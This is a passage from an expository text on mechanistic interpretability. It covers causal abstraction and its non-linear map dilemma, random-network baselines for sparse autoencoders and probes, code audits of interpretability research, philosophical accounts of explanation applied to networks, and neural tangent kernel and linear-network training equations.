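The lamp experiments transplanted the value of one unit at a time. In larger networks, a single feature is often spread over many units, so researchers need a more general way to say that a network carries out an algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed one, called causal abstraction, from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. In the version that researchers normally use, the test has six steps:

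1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones.
2. Choose an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new numbers.
3. Give each inner variable of the algorithm its own block of these numbers, without overlaps.
4. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one of its variables the value that it has for the source.
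5. Run the network on the base and apply the map. Replace that variable's block with its contents for the source, reverse the map, and let the network finish.
6. Compare the two outputs.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every choice of inputs and variables, including transplants of several variables at once. Researchers test a sample of cases and report the percentage in which the outputs agree, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. In the lamp network, the accuracy is 100% with a map that leaves the activations as they are and uses h₁ as the block for "at least one on" and h₂ as the block for "both on". For bigger networks, researchers find the map by gradient descent, which adjusts it to make the outputs agree as often as possible.

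The definition puts no limit on how complicated the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this makes the definition uninformative. Under conditions they consider reasonable, for any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network.

The main condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough map can in effect look up the input, work out what the algorithm's variables should be, and write them into their blocks. After a transplant, the reverse map can pick out activations that lead the network to the required output. The map has done the algorithm's work. (The other conditions are that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that every output is reachable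 from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.)

The small lamp network fails the main condition. Its activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 whichever single switch is on, so no map can recover which switch it was, and the second algorithm stays refuted. Large networks rarely discard information this way. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) almost certainly meets the condition when its weights are random.

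A theorem that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they also trained some maps. One task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. Of the sizes they tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million weights, ever learn the task.

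With a flexible map, an eight-layer neural network, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly or almost perfectly. The 410-million-weight model starts to get the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was close to 100% accurate from the start. A researcher who saw only that accuracy would conclude that an untrained network had an algorithm for a task it couldn't do.

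A simpler task was to determine whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, with the items in each pair either both equal or both unequal. On this task, the most flexible map reached over 80% even with a random network. But one of the three algorithms the researchers tried never rose much above 50% with any map, although a perfect map exists according to the theorem. They attribute this to the map still being too small. False matches can therefore be hard to find in practice, but this difficulty is a poor safeguard if it depends on researchers using weak maps.

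One obvious reply is to restrict the maps. Researchers have mostly used linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't do much computing of their own. Under this restriction the claim can fail, and on the sentence task it did, except in the fully trained model, where linear maps came close to a perfect match. Flexible maps needed fewer layers as training went on, which suggests that we can learn something from a map's simplicity that we can't learn from its accuracy alone.

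Sutter and colleagues agree that a linear restriction avoids the theorem, but they point to growing evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear forms. A linear map would miss this information, and a map flexible enough to find it might itself supply the algorithm. They call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier and never settled it, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing that the network has learned it. A result with a linear map is still useful if the researcher states it as a claim about linear maps and compares it with the result for an untrained network.

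### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check for chance results. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, much like the one used in the scrambling tests for saliency maps.

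Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and several random versions of it. One version was the model before any training. Another had new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. A third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word). In a control, each token received fresh random numbers every time it appeared, which left no consistent pattern to find.

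A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe, so researchers use a language model. They give it passages in which a latent is active, and it writes an explanation. They then give it passages with some tokens marked, and it uses the explanation to predict whether the latent was active on those tokens. A high score means the explanation is good enough to predict the latent's activity. Heap and colleagues did this for 100 latents from each autoencoder.

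The control scored close to chance, but the random networks scored far above chance and in many cases about as well as the trained network. The gap between trained and random networks was narrow for the largest models and wider for the smallest. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations showed a broadly similar pattern.

The scores were correct, because even a random network gives each token its own consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that is active only for the word "cat", and "the word cat" is a good explanation of that latent. But the pattern comes from the text, not from the network's training. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. Most latents in the random networks responded to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of the trained networks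 responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent something more abstract than single words.

The study therefore shows that a high average score can't serve as evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something in a trained network, but it doesn't show that they find nothing. Earlier work had found that similar scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and that autoencoders found much more structure in a trained chess-playing model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ from chess because linguistic concepts already appear as rare, separate words. They recommend routine use of random baselines, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether the method beats them.

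*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value is the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so a meaningful test can take little computation.

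The paper tries this on three sets of probes, with 100 random networks for each. The first set predicted whether sentences from film reviews were positive, using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The second set predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers of BERT passed the new test.

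The third set repeated an experiment that looked for a map of the world inside a language model by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone, before any layers were applied, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers on top of the same trained embeddings reduced it to about 38% by the end. In the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which is overwhelming evidence that training the layers had added something.

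BERT's activations contain information about whether a review is positive, even if BERT fails this test. A random network's activations contain it too, because they retain some trace of words like "awful" in the text. The test concerns the further claim that training taught the network to represent sentiment. Failing it doesn't rule that claim out, because 1,000 sentences may have been too few to detect a modest effect, and BERT's later layers were starting to do better than the random ones.

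The choice of random network also affects what the comparison tests. Randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests whether training the later layers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which comparison they made, what question the explanation answers, what kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, and how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one the method returned. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

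As the paper notes, beating chance is a low bar. A comparison with chance would not help researchers choose among the 85 circuits, since each reproduces the network's answers perfectly. It guards against finding a mechanism where there is none, but researchers still need further interventions to rule out rival accounts of a mechanism that exists.

### Rerunning the code

All of this assumes that the experiments were carried out as described. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, complain that reviewers usually read a paper without running its code. They built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that runs the code, checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings carry over to a new model or new data.

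They tried the system on 30 pieces of research in mechanistic interpretability. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten answering open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Of the 30, 93% failed at least one check on reproducibility and 80% failed at least one on coherence, but only 10% failed one on whether the findings generalized. Typical faults included code that wouldn't run, missing files, and conclusions based on too little evidence. In one case, code meant to validate the data checked only whether items were on a list, not whether they were suitable for the task.

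Human judges examined the same research with the same checklists, taking an average of 2.2 hours for each piece, and found 87 failures. The system found 67 of those and 51 that the judges had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running the code, or from seeing it at all, its agreement with the judges fell from over 80% to about 45% on average.

These figures are weak evidence about the published literature. AI agents produced two thirds of the sample, although the human-written code had similar faults. A piece of research also counted as failing if it missed any item on a list of up to eleven, and the system recorded a failure if any of its three runs did. Three of the paper's own authors served as the human judges, and only one judged each piece. The study does support its narrower conclusion that running the code reveals faults that readers of the paper miss.

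Code that runs perfectly can still support the wrong account. Any of the 85 circuits would pass an audit of this kind, because anyone who reran the search would find it again. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for review that continues after publication and covers interpretation as well as execution. They propose a public platform where people attach replications, failed replications and criticisms to existing work, since these are now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. The community would gradually turn what it learned into guidelines, and a further system would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. They cite reporting standards in biology and medicine as precedents, but warn that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is.

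This is still a proposal, with no audit results. Its main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Rerunning the code from the first two studies might only have confirmed both results.

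## When an equation counts as an explanation of an output

Those contradictory studies were all attempts to identify which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Physicists often explain an event by deriving it from an equation instead. Anyone with a neural network's weights already has an equation that gives every output exactly, but whether that equation explains anything depends on what we want explained and what we require of an explanation.

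### What needs explaining

We could ask at least three questions about the two-unit network. Why is the output 6 when the input is (1, 2)? Why does a small increase in the second input raise the output near (1, 2) but lower it near (2, 1)? And why does the network have these weights? Similarly, a hospital might ask why a network marked one scan as high-risk, why it marks scans from a particular machine as high-risk more often, or why training produced a network that does this.

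The output of 6 is a single event that we can derive from the weights and the input. Explaining how the second input affects the output takes a general statement about the network, because that effect is a pattern. The second inner unit switches on when 2x₁ is greater than 3x₂, and it then contributes −3 for each unit of x₂, which outweighs the +2 that comes through the other inner unit. Explaining the weights themselves would require the training data, the starting weights and the equations of training, as well as the finished network.

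### Laws and conditions

The classic account of explanation by derivation dates from 1948, when Hempel and Oppenheim illustrated it with a thermometer. If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Some of the statements in this explanation describe the particular case, for example that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Others are general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail what happened:

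L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (conditions of the case)
Therefore E (the event)

The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and the derivation must need at least one of the laws. Philosophers call this account of explanation the deductive-nomological model, from "nomos", the Greek word for law.

The two-unit network seems to fit the model perfectly. With r again replacing negative numbers with zero, the derivation is:

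Law: for every input, the output is 2·r(x₁ + x₂) + r(2x₁ − 3x₂)
Condition: the input is (1, 2)
Therefore the output is 2·3 + 0 = 6

The same argument works for a network of any size. If this model of explanation is right, every output of every network already has an explanation, including the outputs that interpretability researchers are still trying to explain.

The "law" is suspect partly because it contains the weights of one particular network. If we count the weights among the conditions instead, the law that remains is the general formula for networks of this design. That formula only defines the design, so the derivation becomes arithmetic that no experiment could contradict. In the thermometer example, by contrast, somebody had to discover how much mercury expands. Philosophers have never had an easy way to settle what counts as a law, and *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*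 (Salmon, 1989) lists the problem among the most vexing for this model of explanation.

### Flagpoles and hexed salt

Two standard objections to the model apply regardless of what counts as a law. A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines entail and explain the length of the shadow. The length of the shadow, the angle and the same law also entail the height of the pole, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

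We can reason backwards through the two-unit network in the same way. If the inputs are never negative, we can deduce from the weights, the output of 6 and the first input of 1 that the second input is 2. This derivation is valid, but it doesn't explain why the second input was 2. The objection doesn't apply to the forward equation, because that equation follows the direction of the calculation. But the deductive model gives no reason to prefer that direction, so a valid derivation isn't enough for an explanation.

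The other objection is that the model allows irrelevant premises. Suppose someone casts a spell on a spoonful of salt and stirs it into water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves. This argument meets every requirement of the model, but the spell has no effect on whether the salt dissolves.

The derivation of 6 has a similar fault. The second inner unit is off at (1, 2), so its weight in W₂ is multiplied by zero. That weight is 1, but the output would still be 6 if it were 1,000. The unit's two weights in W₁ matter only because they keep it off, and many other values would do the same. So the output doesn't depend on the exact values of three of the network's six weights. In a large network, the full derivation could contain millions of irrelevant premises, with nothing to distinguish them from the relevant ones.

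### Explained but not understood

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks can be explained in the same way as any other phenomenon, under any of four established accounts of explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades breast tissue density in mammograms. In testing, it matched expert assessments 77% of the time on a four-grade scale, and a hospital later used it in its clinic.

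| Account | What does the explaining | For the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Laws and conditions that entail the event | The weights, the architecture and the pixel values entail the grade |
| Inductive-statistical | Statistical laws that make the event probable | Details of the training and the data make accurate grades probable |
| Causal-mechanical | Causal processes and their interactions | Signals pass between units and combine to give the grade |
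| New mechanist | Parts and their activities, without gaps | Units and layers turn the image into a grade, step by step |

Erasmus and colleagues mainly argue that complexity can't destroy an explanation. When a steel ball rolls towards a magnet, we can explain this by the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody brought a magnet close. We could replace that law with several more detailed laws that entail it, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The new explanation is harder to follow, but it is still a valid derivation from laws. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity harms our understanding rather than the explanation itself. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

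They reply to the hexed salt example that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse but don't stop it from being an explanation. They add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way. That may be true of a network as a whole, since the idle weight in the two-unit network does matter at (2, 1), but the derivation of 6 shows that it isn't true of single outputs.

The distinction between explaining and understanding is useful because people can have a correct explanation and fail to follow it, as students often do. But it doesn't solve the practical problem. If a radiologist asks why a scan got the grade "dense" and receives a list of roughly eleven million weights, they have an explanation by this standard. They still lack whatever people wanted when they asked for explainable networks.

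In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez answers that the claim of Erasmus and colleagues is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or not. He thinks it is false if it means that somebody can always write down a true explanation.

One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would perform equally well. That may prevent anyone from inferring the weights from the data, but anyone who has the file can read them. The objection does apply to a patient or doctor if the developer keeps the weights secret.

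Páez's point about generality is better. Hempel insisted that a law can't be a summary of a finite list of particular facts, and Páez thinks a list of weights is such a summary. It describes one artefact, built for one purpose. In defence of Erasmus and colleagues, the weights define a function that fixes the output even for inputs nobody has tried, so it isn't merely a summary of cases. Kepler's laws also described just one star and its planets. But Newton derived them from laws that don't refer to any particular star, and a trained network's equation lacks that support unless somebody derives the weights from something more general.

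Páez also points out that all four accounts are meant for single events, whereas many people want to explain a whole model, which is more like a law. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that explaining laws "presents peculiar problems for which we can offer no solution at present". The difficulty is that we can derive Kepler's laws from a statement that combines them with a law about gases, but this explains nothing. The forward equation has a similar weakness when we use it to explain a pattern. If the mammogram network favours scans from one machine, the equation entails that it does, but only because the equation describes everything the network does.

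He also rejects the other accounts. He argues that saying a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat adds nothing to knowing that it is reliable. He also argues that the "signals" between units are numbers, so describing them as causes is only an analogy. Real currents flow in the hardware, but he sees no way to match them to the steps of the calculation. This seems too strict, because forcing an inner unit to a new value in the lamp experiments changed the output, and researchers can call that a causal effect without tracing any currents.

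### If things had been different

The philosopher James Woodward based his account of explanation on this leaner idea of cause. He argues that an explanation must show how the outcome depends on other things, so that we can work out what would have happened if those things had been different.

This answers both standard objections. A taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting until evening doesn't change the pole's height. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, so the spell isn't part of the explanation. For the same reason, the idle weight in the derivation of 6 isn't part of the explanation either.

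Woodward also requires less of a generalisation than Hempel did. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan 2026) quotes his remark that a useful generalisation may have "exceptions or narrow scope". A statement about a single network can therefore explain something, provided it remains true when we intervene, and this greatly weakens Páez's point about generality. Erasmus and colleagues decline to adopt Woodward's account because it also requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a matter of quality. Páez thinks Woodward's account would have suited networks better than the ones they chose.

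We can use the forward equation to answer "what if" questions exactly, for example that the output would have been 8 if the second input had been 3. We can also change any weight or activation and calculate the result. But each calculation gives only one answer, and we have to know which question to ask. Páez, following other philosophers, ties understanding to a person's ability to draw correct "what if" inferences. Someone who has to rerun a network of eleven million weights for every answer isn't drawing those inferences themselves.

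### Compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard interpretability as a natural science that studies formal objects. Physicists look for mathematics that describes their observations, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and have to experiment to understand it.

What they lack is a compression. If we record the angle of a gently swinging pendulum every second for an hour, we get 3,600 numbers. Ignoring friction, we can reproduce them all from

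θ(t) = A cos(ωt)

with just two numbers, the starting angle A and the rate ω. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with this kind of saving, but they add a caveat. A zip file also reproduces the data from something shorter, and nobody understands the data better for having zipped it. An explanation has to compress the facts into a form that a person can think with. Deleting half a network's weights without changing its answers would give a shorter formula, but probably not a more comprehensible one.

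The formula 2(x₁ + x₂) gives the two-unit network's output near (1, 2) in a compressed form that a person can use. It holds wherever neither input is negative and 3x₂ is at least 2x₁, and a person can see from it, without further calculation, that only the sum of the inputs matters there.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that meet four criteria, so a useful regularity doesn't always qualify. The explanation must be about the model itself, not a product that adds prompts and tools to it. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist, which rules out saying that the aether pushed a pen off a desk. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, though they don't set a test for this.

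The causal-mechanistic criterion excludes explanations that rely only on laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that gets longer when heated. "All metals expand when heated" is a law-based explanation, whereas a mechanistic one describes how the atoms vibrate more and move further apart. By this standard, Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer isn't mechanistic, and neither is a scaling law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the criterion to mark the boundary of a field, and they don't claim that work outside it is useless.

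The forward equation arguably meets all four criteria. It concerns the model, its weights and activations are as real as anything in the network, it proceeds step by step, and a single wrong output would refute it. It also has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, because each of its intermediate results matches the network's activations at that layer. Researchers already have this equation, and the explanation they want differs from it in being more compressed.

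How much to compress depends on the purpose. A rule that is usually within 5% of the output might be good enough for steering a network but not for a safety guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no single explanation is best for every purpose.

They also acknowledge that there may be no compression people can understand, because a network might rely on concepts no human could grasp. Explanatory Optimism is their name for the conjecture that most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour is humanly understandable. They say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it, but they offer no argument that it is true.

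### Short equations and known mechanisms

Scientists who use machine learning to find the equations of physical systems have a related disagreement about what makes an equation interpretable. One popular method, SINDy, starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps the few that best fit the data. Its users often call the resulting equations interpretable because they are short. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) classifies 16 works by how they use the term "interpretability". All 16 associate it with short equations. Eight also associate it with being able to see how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two with knowing the physical mechanism.

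Rowan and Doostan think that the mechanism matters most. They imagine an engineer who pushes on the free end of a beam and fits an equation to how far it bends. With numbers added for illustration, it might be

u = 2F − 0.1F²

where F is the force and u is the displacement. A force of 10 bends the beam by 10, but a force of 15 bends it by only 7.5. An engineer knows that this can't be right, and that the equation has gone beyond the range where it works. They also recognise the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the beam growing stiffer as it bends. But suppose F is hours of study and u is an exam result compared with the average. The equation is just as short, but now nobody can say what the squared term stands for, or whether the decline after ten hours is real.

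In another of their examples, an algorithm finds an equation for the concentration c of a substance. Three of its terms describe how the substance flows, spreads and reacts. The algorithm also adds a term proportional to |∂c/∂x|·c, which is short but corresponds to no known mechanism. They contrast this with a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched material. That formula is a complicated combination of logarithms and exponentials, but they consider it interpretable because engineers know what stored energy does in the theory.

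Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if somebody can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived from them. By this definition, Kepler's laws were short but became interpretable only when Newton derived them about 70 years later. Rowan and Doostan think short equations are useful even before anyone can interpret them, because a future derivation is more likely to arrive at a short equation than at a large neural network. They accept that a new basic principle could never be interpretable under their definition, since there would be nothing to derive it from.

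They are right that being short doesn't make an equation meaningful, but their definition of interpretable is too broad. They would call the energy formula interpretable even if it were a full-sized neural network, because its role is known. Someone who knows that role would still have to run the network to find out how the energy changes as the material stretches further.

Their definition is also hard to apply to networks that classify images or write text, which have no established principles comparable to the conservation of energy. Rowan treats it as an empirical fact that physical systems obey short, simple equations, and he can cite centuries of physics as support. Nobody has a comparable record for trained networks. However, the forward equation gives researchers a starting point for derivations, as it did for 2(x₁ + x₂).

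### Conditions for an explanatory equation

An equation that explains a network's output, and doesn't merely reproduce it, should meet four conditions:

1. **It is shorter than the network**, and in terms that a person can reason with. The forward equation fails here, as does a zipped copy of it.
2. **It holds beyond one case.** "The output for (1, 2) is 6" is very short, but it covers only one input.
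3. **It predicts interventions.** It gives the right result when somebody changes an input, an activation or whatever else it claims the output depends on.
4. **It can fail.** Its range and permitted error are definite enough for a measurement to contradict it.

The rule that the output is 2(x₁ + x₂) meets these conditions for non-negative inputs with 3x₂ at least 2x₁. It replaces six weights with one number and covers infinitely many inputs. It correctly predicts that changing the input from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) will leave the output at 6, and any other result would have refuted it. The claim must include the range because at (2, 1), which is outside it, the rule gives 6 but the network gives 7.

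The rule also has limits as an explanation. We can't use it to predict what happens if somebody forces the second inner unit on, because the rule doesn't include that unit. We can't use it to explain why the network gives both inputs the same weight in this region, either. That would take an equation that derives the trained weights from conditions including the training data and the starting weights.

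## Equations of training that determine the trained output

Equations for a network's trained weights start from the rule that updates the weights during training. In some cases, they also give the network's output on a new input in terms of the training examples.

### How one example changes the output for another

Let f(x) be the network's output at the input x. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the training inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their targets. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which turns training into a smooth motion of the weights θ:

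dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(Xᵢ)

Here ∇f(Xᵢ) lists how fast the output at Xᵢ changes with each weight. The output at any input x changes only because the weights do, so by the chain rule its rate of change is ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, Xᵢ) (f(Xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where K(x, Xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(Xᵢ), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K the name in their title. It is large when the same weights push both outputs in the same direction. The output's rate of change is thus minus the sum, over the training examples, of the kernel times the current error.

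We can check this on the two-unit network, where the training example (1, 2) had an error of 1. The nonzero derivatives of the output were 3 for the first entry of W₂ and 2 and 4 for the top row of W₁, so the kernel of (1, 2) with itself is 3² + 2² + 4² = 29. A step of 0.01 should therefore lower the output by 0.29, from 6 to 5.71. The output fell to 5.713, a slight difference that arises because the prediction is exact only for an infinitely small step.

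The same step changes the output at (2, 1), which wasn't in the training set. The derivatives there are 3 and 1 for W₂, 4 and 2 for the top row of W₁, and 2 and 1 for the bottom row. The kernel between the two inputs is 3·3 + 2·4 + 4·2 = 25, so the output at (2, 1) should fall by 0.25, from 7 to 6.75. Recalculating the output with the new weights gives 6.752.

The kernel depends on the weights, so it changes during training. After this one step, the kernel of (1, 2) with itself has fallen from 29 to about 27.8. In general, we can't solve the equation for the output without also following every weight.

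### Networks wide enough for a fixed kernel

Jacot and colleagues proved that this difficulty disappears in very wide networks if each layer's weights are suitably scaled. As the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on which random weights the network started with and stays constant throughout training. It then depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, though their experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

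Rough arithmetic shows why the kernel hardly changes during training. In a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, weights of about 1, and an output divided by 100 (the square root of the width), changing one weight by 1 changes the output by about 1/100. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to this influence, so correcting an error of about 1 moves each weight by about 1/100. Each movement changes the output by only about 1/10,000, but 10,000 of them together change it by about 1. Each weight has moved by only about 1% of its size, so the derivatives that make up the kernel have hardly changed.

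With a fixed kernel, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an exact solution. If training continues until the errors vanish, the output at any input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) K⁻¹ (y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the output at x before training, f₀ on its own is the list of starting outputs at the training inputs, and y is the list of targets. K is the table of kernel values among the training inputs, and k(x) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them. Everything on the right is available before training starts, so we can calculate what the trained network will output without training it.

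### An example with two training inputs

Suppose the kernel of each training input with itself is 2, and the kernel between them is 1, so that K is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The targets are 1 and 0, and all the outputs start at zero. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors, output minus target, which start at −1 and 0. The kernel equation becomes

de₁/dt = −2e₁ − e₂
de₂/dt = −e₁ − 2e₂

Adding the two equations shows that e₁ + e₂ decays as e⁻³ᵗ, and subtracting them shows that e₁ − e₂ decays as e⁻ᵗ. The decay rates, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues of K.

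Now take a new input whose kernel values with the two training inputs are 1.5 and 1. The table follows all three outputs.

| Time | First example (target 1) | Second example (target 0) | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.192 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 0.791 | 0.159 | 0.554 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.654 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

The output at the new input ends at 2/3, the sum of the contributions from the two training examples. Over training, the corrections for the first example total 2/3 and those for the second total −1/3. Multiplying these totals by the kernel values gives 1.5 · 2/3 = +1 from the first example and 1 · (−1/3) = −1/3 from the second. The second example has an effect even though its output was right at the start, because training on the first example raised that output above its target, and the correction that brought it back down also lowered the output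 at the new input.

Without the second example, the output would have been 1.5/2 = 0.75, not the 1 we would get by simply dropping the −1/3, because the first example would then have needed less correction. Gradient times input can be misread in the same way, by taking a pixel's score as the effect of removing that pixel. Here, though, we can also use the equation to find the effect of removal, by leaving out the example and calculating again. We can also change a target. If the second target were 1 instead of 0, the trained output for the new input would be 5/6.

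The formula covers every input, predicts the effect of changing the training data, and can be proven wrong. Its weakness as an explanation is its length. For 50,000 training images, the answer is a sum of 50,000 contributions, and the table K has 2.5 billion entries.

The eigenvalues give a shorter description by showing which patterns in the targets the network learns early. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern for the largest is nearly constant across the images, so such a network would learn the average target about 40 times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. They suggest that stopping training early can help because the network has not yet learned the slower patterns, which are often mostly noise.

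### Checks at finite width

Real networks have layers of finite width, so the formula only approximates them. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error for networks trained on squared error, with inputs of limited size and a small enough learning rate. With probability as close to 1 as we like, the gap between the network's output and the formula's is at most a constant divided by the square root of the width, throughout training. This holds for each input separately, not just on average. But the constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for a particular network, such as one with 2,048 units in each layer.

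Lee and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network with five hidden layers of that width on 256 photographs of horses and planes. They used only the kernel at the start of training to calculate how the outputs for individual photographs would change, and the actual outputs followed the calculation closely. They also trained a wide residual network on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 collection, this time comparing it with a simplified model trained alongside it. The simplified model's output is linear in its weights, which has the same effect as freezing the kernel. The outputs of the two models again agreed well. The mismatch grew with the size of the data set and shrank with the width. It could become much worse late in training if they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

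Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel tended to grow during training in narrower networks, which may explain why these networks learned faster than the theory predicts.

### When the kernel moves

The kernel equation itself holds whether or not the kernel is fixed. Integrating it over training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, Xᵢ) (fₜ(Xᵢ) − yᵢ) dt

where the subscript t marks the values at time t. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a general version of this for any differentiable model, whatever its architecture. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that it still holds if the learning rate varies during training. Since actual training takes finite steps, *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives a version that is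 exact for them. It moves the weights in a straight line from each step to the next, and compares the gradient at the new input all along that line with the training gradients at the start of the step. This would remove the discrepancy between 5.71 and 5.713.

These formulas divide the change in a single output among the training examples, for networks of any width. But nobody can use them to predict the output, because evaluating the integral requires a record of the weights throughout training, and anyone with that record already has the trained network. Like the forward equation, they are exact and apply to every case, but they don't compress anything.

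### Strong patterns first

Linear networks are a different simplification, in which the kernel changes but we can still solve the equations. A linear network has no activation functions, so one with two layers computes W₂W₁x. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network trains.

The equations assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, so all that matters about the data is the table of correlations between inputs and targets. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the targets and has a strength, s. If the inputs are animals and plants and the targets are their properties, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

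Saxe and colleagues also assume that the starting weights line up with the modes, so that the modes don't interfere with each other. Let a and b be the weights that carry one mode through the first and second layers. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they remain equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

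Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e⁻²ˢᵗ)

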